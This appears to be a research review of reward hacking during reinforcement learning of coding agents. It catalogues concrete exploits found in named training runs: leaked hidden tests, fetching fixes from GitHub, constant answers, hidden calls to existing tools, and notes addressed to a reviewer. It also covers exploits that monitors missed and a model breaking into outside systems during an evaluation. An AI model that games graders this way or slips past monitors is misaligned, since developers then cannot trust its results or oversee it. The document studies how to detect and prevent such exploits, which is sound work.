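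Comparing finished models is easier than tracking one model through training, but it can't show when exploiting began. In Thaman's tests, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, at 13.9%. It went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same pretrained model but was then trained mainly on worked examples, had a rate of 0.6%. Because all of their training after pretraining was different, reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference.

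## What training runs found after their environments had been audited

Unlike the researchers who planted flaws, developers of large training runs don't know in advance which exploits to watch for. They audit their environments before training, then read rollouts for signs of cheating as training proceeds. The developers of Avalon-M1, MiMo-V2.6 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview have described doing both, and all of them kept finding flaws after training began. But developers can find a flaw late for reasons unrelated to how much training the policy needed to reach it.

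### The audits before training

Xiaomi's developers describe the most thorough preparation. In their early experiments, coding agents often earned the reward by finding the published fix for a bug instead of working one out. One agent that had to repair an old version of pytest, a Python testing tool, installed a newer release and read the fix in its source code. Other agents downloaded the corrected file from GitHub or read the change history of the bug's ticket.

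To close these routes, Xiaomi's developers deleted build logs, test output, compiled files and caches that could reveal a solution, and removed every git commit made after the task's starting point. They cut the containers off from the network and instructed agents not to retrieve existing solutions. They also wrote training examples in which the model reflects on its own earlier cheating and corrects it, and used them before reinforcement learning began.

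The hack agent then attacked the cleaned environments. The developers gave it example exploits from their early experiments, such as recovering a solution from a cache or from a copy of the project already installed in the container. The agent checked for these and searched for others, and it repeatedly found new weaknesses after repairs. The developers tracked the share of environments that were still hackable in each round, until the agent found none.

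Anthropic also reviews environments before training to find reward hacks and prompts that do not match what the grader rewards, according to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the risks of Mythos Preview. Anthropic fixed numerous problems this way. It has not measured how many problems the review misses, but it knows that the model trained on some flawed environments that got through.

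Zarov and colleagues audited the Avalon-M1 environments before launch but say little about how. They describe in detail the audits they ran on rollouts once training started.

### What Avalon-M1's rollouts revealed

Every one to three days, Zarov and colleagues took between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions from the training run and reduced each to a record of its tool results, rewards, errors and reason for stopping. They ran four kinds of check on these records:

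- They looked for events that should never happen in any environment, such as a session with two final results or a reward that is not a finite number.
- They counted the sessions lost to crashes.
- They searched the agents' commands and the tools' output for suspicious patterns, such as reading the grader's files, fetching code from GitHub, or running a script over the whole set of public tests.
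- They examined the scores. If many sessions end on exactly the same score, a constant answer is probably earning it. For the three best sessions in each environment, they also rebuilt the submission from the agent's edits and checked what it did.

The WebAssembly interpreter task is an example of how the score check works. Printing "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score. Honest interpreters of varying quality should get different scores, but 53 of 225 sessions ended on exactly 28.74.

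The pattern search finds only exploits that somebody has thought to look for. The score check can find others, but it is weak against an exploit that earns a middling and variable reward. Small rounds can also miss rare exploits. Spread evenly, 10,000 sessions come to about 68 per environment. If agents use an exploit in 1% of an environment's sessions, a round of that size has only about a 50% chance of including a session with the exploit. A round of 100,000 sessions would almost certainly include one.

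Over the whole run, the developers merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories and also changed the shared sandbox and agent software. The table lists the flaws that let agents get reward they had not earned. One environment can appear in several rows.

| Flaw | Typical form | Environments fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked references | Answers, marking criteria or hidden test names in feedback, metadata or error messages | 60 |
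| Constant-answer floors | "Always fail", or a copy of the input, earns much of the score | 16 |
| Delegation | A program meant to be written from scratch calls an existing tool | 15 |
| Recoverable solutions | The fix is in git history, mounted files or an online source, or the grader trusts a file the agent can change | 14 |
| Reward design | Reward rises with the number of tool calls, or passive play earns as much as active play | 11 |
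| Lookup tables | The submission contains stored outputs for the public tests | 2 |

Many of the remaining fixes dealt with faults that kept honest agents from earning reward. In 34 environments, the grader marked answers incorrectly or the task was impossible to pass, and in 49 the session could fail partway through. Zarov and colleagues warn that training treats a false zero as a real result. Such faults can also make exploits spread faster. If honest solutions to a task wrongly score zero, an exploit that still works may be the only rewarded rollout in its group.

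Zarov and colleagues conclude that "the policy is the most thorough auditor", because they first found many of these classes of flaw in rollouts and not by reviewing code. This tells us little about how much training a policy needed to reach the flaws. The most common flaw was also one of the easiest to trigger. In SWE-rebench V2, a set of software repair tasks, every failed submission returned a list of the hidden tests by name. Even a weak policy would trigger this leak often, and an auditor who read the feedback from one failed attempt would have seen it before training. Leaks through rare error messages would have been harder to find, because an attempt has to cause the error first.

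An auditor could also have found the high scores for trivial answers without a trained policy, by submitting such an answer once to each of two environments. One environment asked for a driver that compiles graphics programs, and 93% of the visible compilation cases were supposed to fail. The three best scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.76, and a driver that rejected everything earned about 80% of each. The best honest driver scored 0.37. In a chemistry environment, the agent had to name the ingredients of a given compound. Naming the compound itself scored 0.67 because it resembles its ingredients, while honest wrong answers averaged between 0.37 and 0.59. After finding these flaws, the developers added tests that require every trivial submission to score close to zero.

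Other flaws in the table require a capable policy. The Redis server written in Python and the lookup table for the C compiler both depended on programs that an early policy would struggle to write. At least one suspected leak shows up only in averages over many rollouts. In a cricket-betting environment, the agents won 61.8% of their bets, compared with the 57.5% expected if the market were well calibrated. Zarov and colleagues think the model may have remembered match results from pretraining.

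### A low rate that the grader helped to keep low

Xiaomi's developers kept auditing after the hack agent ran out of exploits, regularly searching training rollouts for cheating and using what they found to repair the environments further. During training, a grading agent also compared the attempts at each coding task and set an attempt's reward to zero when it confirmed that the attempt relied on a leaked or external answer. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that the share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training for both the large and the small model.

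If 2% of rollouts were exploits, a step of 25,088 would still contain about 500 of them, so they were not necessarily too rare to learn from. The correction kept them from being reinforced. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts at a task pass and one of the four copied a leaked answer. Without the correction, the copying attempt has an advantage of 0.75 over the group average. With it, the copying attempt counts as a failure, the average falls to 0.19, and the attempt's advantage becomes −0.19, so training makes copying less likely. If the copied answer is the only pass, every reward in the group becomes zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

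The 2% also includes only the cheating that the grader could confirm. The grader compared attempts mainly in groups with both passes and failures, so it would have missed a task on which the agent cheated in all 16 attempts. The figure leaves out exploits that don't involve copying a leaked answer, such as tampering with the tests.

In another experiment, Xiaomi's developers trained the smaller model on coding tasks alone, once with the grading agent and once without it. Without the grader, the policy increasingly wrote code to get past the tests, for example by suppressing errors, relaxing input checks, or changing settings that mattered only during evaluation. With the grader, the policy tended to write smaller patches that kept to the request. Some of the habits learned without the grader are bad engineering rather than exploits. But the environments had already been screened for cheating,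 and although their tests were unable to detect such habits from the start of training, the policy adopted them gradually.

### Three days of training discarded

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview for two reasons, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic thinks this habit spread from environments whose prompts did mention one. The model also kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding more and more disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these behaviours, changed the environments to keep it from learning them again, and resumed training.

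By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated review covered every environment before and during training, but a person had to decide what to do about each flag, and staff could not keep up with the problems. The company also found that some runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's private reasoning. It tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. According to the risk update, a technical error had exposed the reasoning to the reward code in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes.

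In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It asked the people responsible for each environment to test and repair it, and rebuilt the review process. Each repaired environment had to pass the new review before it could be used in another training run. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. The problems included reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration, so the share with a usable exploit was presumably smaller.

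Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some of the detector's correct flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer.

### Exploits found without training

The Avalon-M1 experience suggests that a developer must train a policy to learn what is wrong with an environment, but the other two accounts show that this is not always necessary. Xiaomi's hack agent found many exploits that the developers had never observed in training, and Anthropic found many of its flawed environments while re-testing and reviewing them during the freeze.

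Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Anthropic model on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. Monitors had caught a model hacking some of these environments in a real training run, and reviewers had identified others by inspecting them. The new model learned to cheat. The experiment does not separate the two groups of environments, so it cannot show whether a policy would learn the same exploits that reviewers find.

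A hack agent has instructions to cheat and a list of known exploits, so it can go directly to a weakness that an ordinary policy, which is trying to do the task, might reach once in a million rollouts. But the policy makes far more attempts, and its skills change during the run. Each can therefore find exploits that the other misses, and Xiaomi's developers kept auditing because they expected the policy to find some that the hack agent had missed.

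The Avalon-M1 run may also be a direct test of how much screening misses. Its coding tasks included an environment named MiMo, presumably based on tasks that Xiaomi released. Zarov and colleagues found the finished solution still on the main git branch in 519 of the environment's 2,698 tasks, which is the kind of leak that Xiaomi's cleanup was meant to remove. But they do not say which release they used or whether the hack agent had screened it, and repackaging the tasks for a different training system could have brought the branch back.

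### When closing one exploit opens the way to another

When developers close an exploit, the policy often moves to a different one, which is called displacement. In the clearest case from the Avalon-M1 run, agents turned to GitHub after the developers deleted the git history. In the audit of that environment, OpenSWE, the 24 sessions that did so averaged 0.58 and the other 42 averaged 0.05, so about a third of the sessions accounted for nearly 90% of the reward. In SWE-rebench V2, network fetches accounted for 11 of the 19 perfect scores.

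This happens because, under the growth equations, an exploit spreads only if it earns more than the policy's average attempt. Suppose nine in ten rollouts copy the fix from git history and earn 1, and the rest earn 0.05. The average is then about 0.9, so training discourages an attempt that fetches the fix from GitHub and earns 0.58. If the developers delete the history, the average falls to about 0.05. Fetching the fix from GitHub still earns 0.58, but that is now 0.53 above average, so training reinforces it.

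The policy may also have learned most of the second exploit from the first. An agent that has learned to copy from git history already looks for a published fix before attempting its own. Without the history, the only new step is getting the fix from somewhere else. The probability p of fetching it from GitHub could therefore be well above its value at the start of training, even if the policy had never been rewarded for doing so.

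The developers of Qwen3-Coder-Next, another coding model, also saw new exploits after an early repair. They had removed the links, branches and tags that connect a local copy of a project to its later history. In the later stages of reinforcement learning, agents tried to reconnect the copy to GitHub or download the history with other commands. Because these exploits came after both the repair and long training, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

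Zarov and colleagues could not switch off the network, because setting up a task often requires downloading packages. They built a filter outside the sandbox that allows or blocks individual addresses, and tightened it after setup but before the agent's first command. For Go projects, a public package server supplies any later version, including those that contain the fix, and copies of the project under other owners' names carry the same versions, so the team had to block the project and every copy by name before allowing the package server.

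Agents also switched to other exploits when the developers tried to stop them from using existing software in tasks that required building a program from scratch. After the Redis server, the developers found a Markdown parser in Go that had copied an existing library under a new name, and a Python version of git that passed some of its work to a standard comparison tool. Restricting what a program can reach while it runs does not help if the borrowed code is inside the program. For Rust tasks, the developers now check both the source code and the build. They forbid the language feature that lets a program bypass the checks, and reject any finished program that contains the functions for starting another program.

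A careless repair can add a new flaw. Zarov and colleagues considered making the grader stop with an error whenever its protective jail failed to start. They decided against it because an agent could then break the jail on purpose and turn every grade into an error. Such an exploit would not count as late, because the repair would have created the flaw.

In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) concludes that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or when easier ways to cheat are blocked.

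Alternately attacking and repairing a grader does not reliably eliminate exploits. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) pairs one agent that attacks a grader with another that repairs it. On KernelBench, a set of tasks in writing fast code for graphics chips, the repairs cut the success rate of known attacks from 62% to 0%. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which tests work at a command line, the rate fell only from 50% to 39%. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) uses a similar loop that searches for attacks again after each accepted repair, and describes a case in which each new search found a different way past the grader. No model was being trained in these loops, so a new exploit can replace a repaired one without weight updates, and the next exploit may already be within the attacker's ability.

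### Patching the same rules up to a hundred times

In a production run, developers repair environments at irregular times while much else changes. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built SocioHack, where repairs happen on schedule. It consists of 72 simulated environments, each with written rules, such as an airline's ticket conditions, and a score to maximise. The policy reads the rules and writes a plan. A second language model identifies the plan's actions, works out what they would achieve, and scores the result.

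After each training iteration, the system turns every loophole that the policy has exploited into a written patch and adds it to the prompt. A plan that violates a patch earns nothing, and a plan that beats the best score so far earns extra reward. The rules and the simulator stay the same, so every loophole exists from the start, and the policy finds the later ones only after the system has closed the earlier ones.

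For 32 of the environments, Liu and colleagues took real regulations and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. In the one on American drug patents, the policy first found that a drug company could repeatedly obtain 30-month delays to the approval of a cheaper generic version. Congress has allowed only one such delay since 2003. After the system patched this, the policy's next loopholes involved settlements in which the drug company pays a rival to stay off the market, a practice that the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. The later patches resemble bills that Congress has not passed.

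Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 iterations in five environments. In most of them, the score peaked early, but the policy kept finding new loopholes until the end, so an auditor watching only the score would have thought the search was over. Many of the later loopholes scored lower and kept the old mechanism while following the wording of the patches more closely. In the drug-patent and credit-card environments, the policy changed its plans to fit each patch but kept the same underlying scheme.

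Liu and colleagues also compared training with three search methods that use the same number of rollouts but leave the model's weights unchanged. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes that each method found. The last two columns cover invented rules with planted loopholes, set in realistic institutions and fictional worlds respectively.

| Method | Real rules | Invented, realistic | Invented, fictional |
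|---|---|---|---|
| One large sample, no patches | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Repeated prompting with the growing list of patches | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Evolving a population of prompts | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

On real rules, training found more than any search with a frozen model, and a larger share of what it found matched a known loophole. Repeated prompting used the same patches, so the gap between it and training shows what weight updates add when a policy has to keep finding new loopholes. But a single large sample from the untrained model found 54% of the loopholes, so most of what training discovered was already within that model's reach. On the fictional rules, the large sample found more than training did. Liu and colleagues explain that the invented rules have their flaws concentrated in a few planted loopholes, which a policy soon exhausts,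 whereas real rules have several that interact.

They also raised the penalties in the scoring rules by up to a factor of 20. The policy took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the loopholes. Stronger penalties like these delay exploits more than they prevent them, and the simulated monitor that caught 90% of test replacements in the LeetCode experiments had a similar effect.

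The setting is a rough model of displacement in coding environments. The policy writes one plan and does not act in a file system, and a language model judges both the outcome and whether the plan matches a known loophole. The policy also reads a description of every closed loophole, which an agent in a coding sandbox does not. The table's comparison varies the training but not the patches, so it cannot show how many later loopholes the policy would have found if nobody had closed the earlier ones.

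### Late discovery and late reach

When a developer discovers an exploit depends on how they search for it as well as on what the policy does. One example comes from an evaluation rather than from training. In January 2026, during a cybersecurity test, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems that belonged to other organisations. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents in July but missed this one. Staff found it in August, about seven months after it happened, while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

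A flaw found late in a training run could have at least three explanations besides the policy needing long training to reach it. Agents may have exploited it earlier without anyone noticing. The environment may have entered the run late. Or the audit before training may have been too weak to find an exploit that the starting policy could already use.

It is hard to rule out that a policy used an exploit earlier in training without anyone noticing, because monitors miss whole kinds of exploit. When Anthropic tested its training monitor on a varied set of realistic reward hacks, the monitor detected about 90% of them often enough to rate them a severe problem. It did not reliably catch agents that completed only the graded part of a task, or that stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. These hacks look much like ordinary work, so a policy could use them for a long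 time before anyone identified them. The error that exposed private reasoning went unnoticed in the same way. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it did not depend on anything the policy learned.

A model's general tendency to cheat can also go unnoticed. Anthropic says it did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's propensity to reward hack until late in training, and the model may have been cheating for much of the run by then. The experience led the company to start building the monitors it used on later models.

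The February rollback is better evidence, because Anthropic must have judged that the earlier checkpoint did not show the behaviours, or showed them much less. The habit of addressing a reviewer therefore became noticeable over about three days of training. Anthropic does not say how far into the run those days fell, so the habit may have formed early.

In the Avalon-M1 run, the regular audits would have revealed an exploit soon after it became common, if one of the checks could detect it. Zarov and colleagues do not report searching older sessions for each new pattern, so a type of GitHub fetch that they first noticed in one round could have started weeks earlier. Xiaomi's grader was in use throughout the run, which makes widespread early copying on coding tasks unlikely, but it would not have revealed other kinds of exploit.

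Zarov and colleagues do not say which flaws were in the environments they added during the run. Anthropic kept changing its environments until the April freeze, two months after the rollback, so the environments that taught Mythos Preview to address a reviewer may have been new. Xiaomi screened its environments before the run, so late additions are a less likely explanation there, but it kept repairing them during training.

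Xiaomi's developers have the strongest case against a weak first audit as the explanation for exploits that appeared during training, because an agent that was trying to cheat had already failed to break any of their environments. The starting policy may still have been able to reach those exploits, since one run of an attacking agent can miss what the next run finds, as happened in Rajan's three audits of the same tasks. For Avalon-M1, a weak first audit is the most likely explanation for many of the flaws, because a failed or trivial submission would have exposed them. Anthropic acknowledges that its review before training let flawed environments through.

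The table summarises how far each developer's evidence excludes these explanations.

| Training run | Used earlier but missed | Environment added or changed late | First audit too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avalon-M1 | Not excluded | Not excluded; some environments joined during the run | Not excluded; probable for many flaws |
| MiMo-V2.6 | Partly excluded, for copied answers in coding tasks | Partly excluded; repairs continued during training | Mostly excluded, up to the hack agent's ability |
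| Claude Mythos Preview, February rollback | Partly excluded by the earlier checkpoint | Not excluded | Not excluded |

Xiaomi's developers did the strongest first audit, but they do not name any exploit that the policy discovered in the final run or give the step at which one appeared. Zarov and colleagues describe many exploits in detail but do not say when they appeared. The best evidence that policies reached exploits only late in these runs is therefore the skill the exploits required. For example, a policy that cannot write a working C compiler cannot hide calls to another compiler in its output, however thorough the audit was.

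Some of the missing dates may be recoverable, because Zarov and colleagues logged every tool call outside the sandbox. If they kept the logs from the first steps, searching them for GitHub fetches in OpenSWE would show whether agents were already fetching from GitHub while the git history was still there.

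## Ways to find these exploits earlier

Developers who read training rollouts find an exploit only after the policy has started to use it. A hack agent can search for exploits earlier, but it can miss some.

Four other methods could reveal some exploits earlier. A developer can train briefly on the environments, start audits from late states, steer a model towards exploits and correct for the steering, or extrapolate from the tasks with the highest exploit rates. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on games, chat answers and short coding problems, so their value for long agent rollouts is partly inferred.

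### A pilot training run

In a pilot run, the developer trains the starting policy on the real environments for a small part of the planned length, searches the rollouts for exploits, and fixes the flaws that allowed them. The full run then starts from the original policy.

The growth equations show how little an exploit can spread during a short pilot run. Suppose the full run is just long enough for an exploit to grow from 0.01% to 50%, and the pilot lasts 1% as long. The table gives the exploit's rate at the end of the pilot and how far into the full run it would reach 50%.

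| Starting rate | Plain: after pilot | Plain: reaches 50% at | Natural: after pilot | Natural: reaches 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97% | 0.6% of the run | 2.2% | 42% of the run |
| 1% | 16% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 10% | 0.11% | 75% |
| 0.01% | 0.0101% | 100% | 0.011% | 100% |

Under plain policy gradient, an exploit must start at a rate of about 1.1% to reach 50% within the pilot, roughly 110 times the starting rate needed in the full run. An exploit that starts at 0.1% reaches 50% a tenth of the way through the full run but barely grows during the pilot. Under natural policy gradient, every rare exploit ends the pilot at about 1.1 times its starting rate. A developer who watches only the exploit rate or the average reward will therefore usually see nothing unusual in the pilot.

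Searching for single instances of an exploit works better. At Xiaomi's batch size, a pilot lasting 1% of a 200-step run is two steps, or 50,176 rollouts. An exploit that occurs in 0.01% of rollouts would appear about five times. The pilot has a 95% chance of containing an exploit that occurs once in 17,000 rollouts, but only a 5% chance of containing one that occurs once in a million. But a fixed policy would produce almost the same exploits in the same number of rollouts, so two large training steps add little to a large audit.

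Taking many small steps would help more. The December 2025 runs with Qwen3-4B used about as many rollouts as this pilot but divided them into 200 updates, and an exploit that started at 0.09% became dominant about halfway through. However, small, noisy updates may lead the policy to different exploits than the real run would.

A pilot run with many updates can show no exploit even when the grader has serious flaws. Lyu and colleagues trained a policy for 300 steps against a language-model judge that accepted a lone opening bracket as the answer to 63% of maths problems. They had not fine-tuned this policy to produce worthless answers more often, and it gave only five in 76,800 responses. It did not learn to exploit the judge.

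They also tested a cheaper check for flaws that the auditor already suspects. It estimates how many rewarded exploits the starting policy will produce per training step, which they call exposure:

exposure = N × p × (share of these exploits that the judge accepts)

Here N is the number of responses per step. To measure p, they sampled 4,000 responses, about 5% of the number used in one training run. They counted an exploit as having taken hold when its rate among the policy's answers rose by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 of their main runs, and each time the exploit with the highest exposure was the first to take hold. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first exploit in only six of the 12. They then recorded predictions before ten further runs and were right in nine.

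Exposure does not predict later takeovers. In three of those ten runs, a second exploit replaced the first, even though the second had started with lower exposure than any exploit that took hold in the main runs. The check also covers only the 14 patterns on the auditor's list. To estimate the exposure of the results-file exploit, an auditor would already have to know about the file.

Pilots on a small model can help predict a run on a larger one. Deng and colleagues also used their simulator, fitted to ten small-model runs, to rank eight training set-ups for the larger model by how soon hacking would reach half of rollouts. The correlation between the predicted and true rankings was 0.85, against 0.67 when they estimated the order from five real runs of each set-up. Hacking took 97% longer on average to reach half of rollouts with four task orderings they chose using the simulator than with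 four ordinary orderings.

The study's full data set took 325 runs and about 9,000 GPU hours, though a developer would need only the ten small runs. The simulator works with exploits that a detector can already label, and the study used two known flaws. A better task order doesn't remove the flaw, so the policy may still exploit it in a longer run.

A smaller or different model can be a poor stand-in for the real policy. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI describes trying to train Qwen3 models to cheat on about 750 coding problems with deliberately flawed graders. Every problem included a hint about the flaw in its grader. Across many training variants, the models learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

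The researchers then fine-tuned several models on examples of some exploits and tested them on others. When told to look for flaws, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B each exploited about 35% of the new problems. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS-20B still exploited about 25%, while Qwen3-32B exploited fewer than 5%. So a pilot run can find no exploits even if the stand-in model is able to cheat, because the model may rarely do so without being told to look for flaws.

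A developer could run the pilot with an instruction to look for flaws. If the instruction raised an exploit's starting rate from 0.01% to 1%, plain policy gradient would need about a hundredth of the time to make it common. The ordinary policy would never reach some of the exploits found this way, so the developer would spend time fixing flaws that might not have mattered.

### Training a policy to attack the grader

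Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a policy specifically to cheat. The target was a reward model, a neural network trained on human preferences to score a language model's answers. They froze it and used reinforcement learning to train a second language model, the hacker, to get high scores from it. A third model, the auditor, read the reward model's internal activations for each answer and estimated the probability A that the answer was genuine. The hacker maximised

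R + λ log A − β KL

where R is the reward model's score. The middle term penalises answers that the auditor suspects. KL measures how far the hacker has moved from its starting policy, and the last term keeps it from producing gibberish. The auditor learned from answers that people had preferred and from hacker answers with suspiciously high scores. The researchers then trained a fresh policy and reduced its reward whenever the auditor suspected an exploit.

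In a test on 500 exploits and 500 good answers, all with high scores, the reward model could not tell the two apart. It gave the exploits an average of 0.89 and the good answers 0.91, while the auditor gave them 0.21 and 0.89. In one of the three tasks, a model could write code that passed the visible tests without solving the problem. Llama-3.1-8B did this in 3.8% of cases before reinforcement learning and 56.9% after ordinary training. The rate after training was only 18.4% when the auditor adjusted the reward, compared with 32.3% when the reward model was retrained on the hacker's answers.

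The experiments also show why a short pilot could miss a flaw in a reward model. On a task where a policy could gain reward by agreeing with users who were wrong, reward and true answer quality rose together for a long time before they diverged. Training a hacker against the frozen reward model lets a developer get past that point before the main run. This requires an extra reinforcement-learning run, training for the auditor, and more settings to tune.

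Agentic environments differ from the setting in this study, where the hacker wrote single answers for a neural network to score and had no files to change, tools to call or long series of steps to complete. The auditor also needed the reward model's activations, which a test script doesn't have. A developer could still train a hacker against a frozen coding environment and use a second set of tests to recognise exploits. But the hacker would start with the same tiny chance of completing a multi-step exploit as any other policy, unless it had instructions, examples or a better starting point.

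The KL penalty could also discourage such exploits. Raising an exploit's frequency from one in a million answers to half of them adds about 6.2 nats of KL, compared with 1.6 for an exploit that starts at 1%. With a large KL coefficient β, the policy might instead learn an exploit that was more common at the start but earns less reward.

### Starting audits from late states

An audit can skip the part of a rollout that the starting policy rarely completes. The auditor takes a long, competent rollout from the strongest model available and saves the sandbox and transcript at several points, such as after the first successful build and after the first complete test run. Other models then continue from each saved point, and the auditor checks what they do.

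Starting from a saved rollout can greatly reduce the number of rollouts an audit needs. In the six-step version of the results-file exploit, p starts at one in a million, so an audit from the beginning needs about 3 million rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the auditor instead continues from a rollout saved after the agent has run the tests and understood what the file is for, only planting the 1 and stopping the script remain. Together these have a probability of 1%, so about 300 continuations give the same 95% chance. An auditor who did not know which point mattered could try 300 continuations from each of 100 points, for a total of 30,000.

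The auditor still needs to estimate how often the policy reaches the saved state on its own. This may almost never happen now but happen much more often after further training.

The idea of returning to a state before exploring comes from work on video games with rare rewards. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue in *First return, then explore* that ordinary algorithms explore such games badly because they forget how to reach promising places, and because the random actions they take on the way back often stop them from getting there. Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of saved game states. It picks one, restores it exactly, takes 100 random actions from there, and adds any new kind of state to the archive.

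In a simulated task, a robot arm had to put an object on a shelf and earned a reward only when it succeeded. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm found no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore quickly found ways to reach all four shelves.

The method introduced in *Go-Explore* (2019) also found a bug in the game Montezuma's Revenge, called the "treasure room curse", that lets a player stay in the room at the end of a level and keep collecting points. In 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level, the best sequence of actions used this bug. A player who cannot finish the level cannot trigger it, so an audit that started a weak player at the beginning of the game would miss it.

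In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) ran many copies of a game in parallel with random actions, usually for 3 to 20 steps at a time. Copies that die restart from the saved state of the surviving copy with the highest score, or from the least familiar state when scores are equal. The search found a previously undocumented bug in Montezuma's Revenge that gives unlimited reward, although researchers had used the game as a benchmark for years.

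Both methods need a way to return to a saved state. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024), a version that uses a large pretrained model to explore, notes that the model can also return by reading the transcript of a past attempt. Ecoffet and colleagues instead trained a policy to travel back to chosen states, which takes more computation because the policy repeats the journey each time. For a coding agent, the equivalent is to rerun the saved commands in a fresh container.

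Williams and colleagues used a simple form of the idea when they had a new model continue real ChatGPT conversations from a random point. Doing the same with a coding agent requires more than the transcript, because the agent's files, installed packages and running programs must match what the transcript describes. For example, if the saved copy omits a background process that the agent started, an exploit that depends on that process will not work.

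Saved states could have helped auditors find several flaws in the Avalon-M1 environments. In one exploit, a C compiler's output called gcc. To find it, an auditor could give a hack agent a working, legitimate compiler, so that the agent would only need to change what the compiler produces. The method would still miss an exploit if the auditor never saved a state that leads to it. A model that continues another model's transcript may also behave differently from one that did the earlier work itself.

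Later checkpoints provide another kind of late state, since the policy itself has changed. An audit of 1,000 rollouts has a 95% chance of finding an exploit once its rate reaches 0.3%. In the plain policy-gradient example, the rate then climbs to 50% in only 3.4% of the full run, or about seven steps in a run of 200. Under natural policy gradient, the same climb takes 63% of the run. An auditor who tests checkpoints only occasionally could easily be too late under plain policy gradient.

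Training already produces thousands of rollouts from each checkpoint, so an audit that repeats the same tasks adds little. An audit is more useful if it covers conditions that training does not, such as a longer time limit, an instruction to cheat, or environments the developer plans to add later. The developer can also use a checkpoint from an earlier run to test new environments before training on them.

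Developers can also question each checkpoint about the tests, as Beigi and colleagues did in their study of flawed test harnesses, and treat high scores on the questions as an early warning. Answering a fixed set of questions takes far less computation than long rollouts. When the researchers changed the grader, the model adapted to whichever flaw still earned reward, so developers would have to update the questions after each repair. Writing the questions also requires knowing at least some ways to fool the grader.

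### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes rare events common in the sample, then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose a policy begins its reasoning with the idea of writing to the results file in one rollout in a million, and carries out the exploit in half of those rollouts. The probability of an exploit through this route is one in 2 million, so ordinary sampling would need about 6 million rollouts for a 95% chance of finding one.

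The auditor can instead write the opening with a second model, called the proposal, and let the policy continue. If xᵢ is the continuation and yᵢ is the opening, the estimate from m attempts is

p̂ = (1/m) Σᵢ E(xᵢ) × P(yᵢ) / Q(yᵢ)

The estimated exploit rate is the average of E × P/Q over all attempts, where E is 1 if the continuation contains a successful exploit and 0 otherwise, P is the probability that the policy would have written the opening itself, and Q is the probability that the proposal writes it. For example, if the policy produces the idea in one attempt in a million and the proposal produces it in one attempt in ten, 1,000 attempts from the proposal contain the idea about 100 times. If half of those lead to exploits, there are about 50, and each counts for 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001. Dividing their total by 1,000 attempts gives an estimate of one in 2 million, which matches the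 policy's true exploit rate.

The estimate is correct on average if the proposal can write every opening that the policy can. But a single estimate is usually too low, because the proposal rarely writes some openings that matter. Suppose the same policy also exploits the file once in 100,000 rollouts after an ordinary opening that the proposal almost never writes. Most samples of 1,000 will contain no such case, so the estimate will stay at about one in 2 million, although the true rate is 21 times higher.

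EleutherAI tested the method in 2026 on 1,200 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type had its own flawed checker, and every problem contained a hint about the flaw. The researchers discarded two types, fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on examples of 14 others, and tested it on the remaining ten. They used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning because it was cheaper, had a more predictable learning curve and avoided software problems.

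To get natural-looking openings for the model's reasoning, researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits with the reasoning left out. The copy's reasoning still resembled the original model's but led to exploits much more often. The researchers used the first words of the copy's reasoning as the opening and let the original model finish. The original model assigned these openings a higher probability than ones written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or by a fine-tuned Qwen model.

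The researchers compared the estimates with rates measured by ordinary sampling, using 64 attempts per problem at the early checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Importance-sampling estimate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

The estimates at checkpoints 1 to 15 were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. Later estimates were closer, although some exceeded 100%, which is impossible for a probability. A few attempts with very large weights can dominate the sum, so the estimates are unstable and can be too high or too low.

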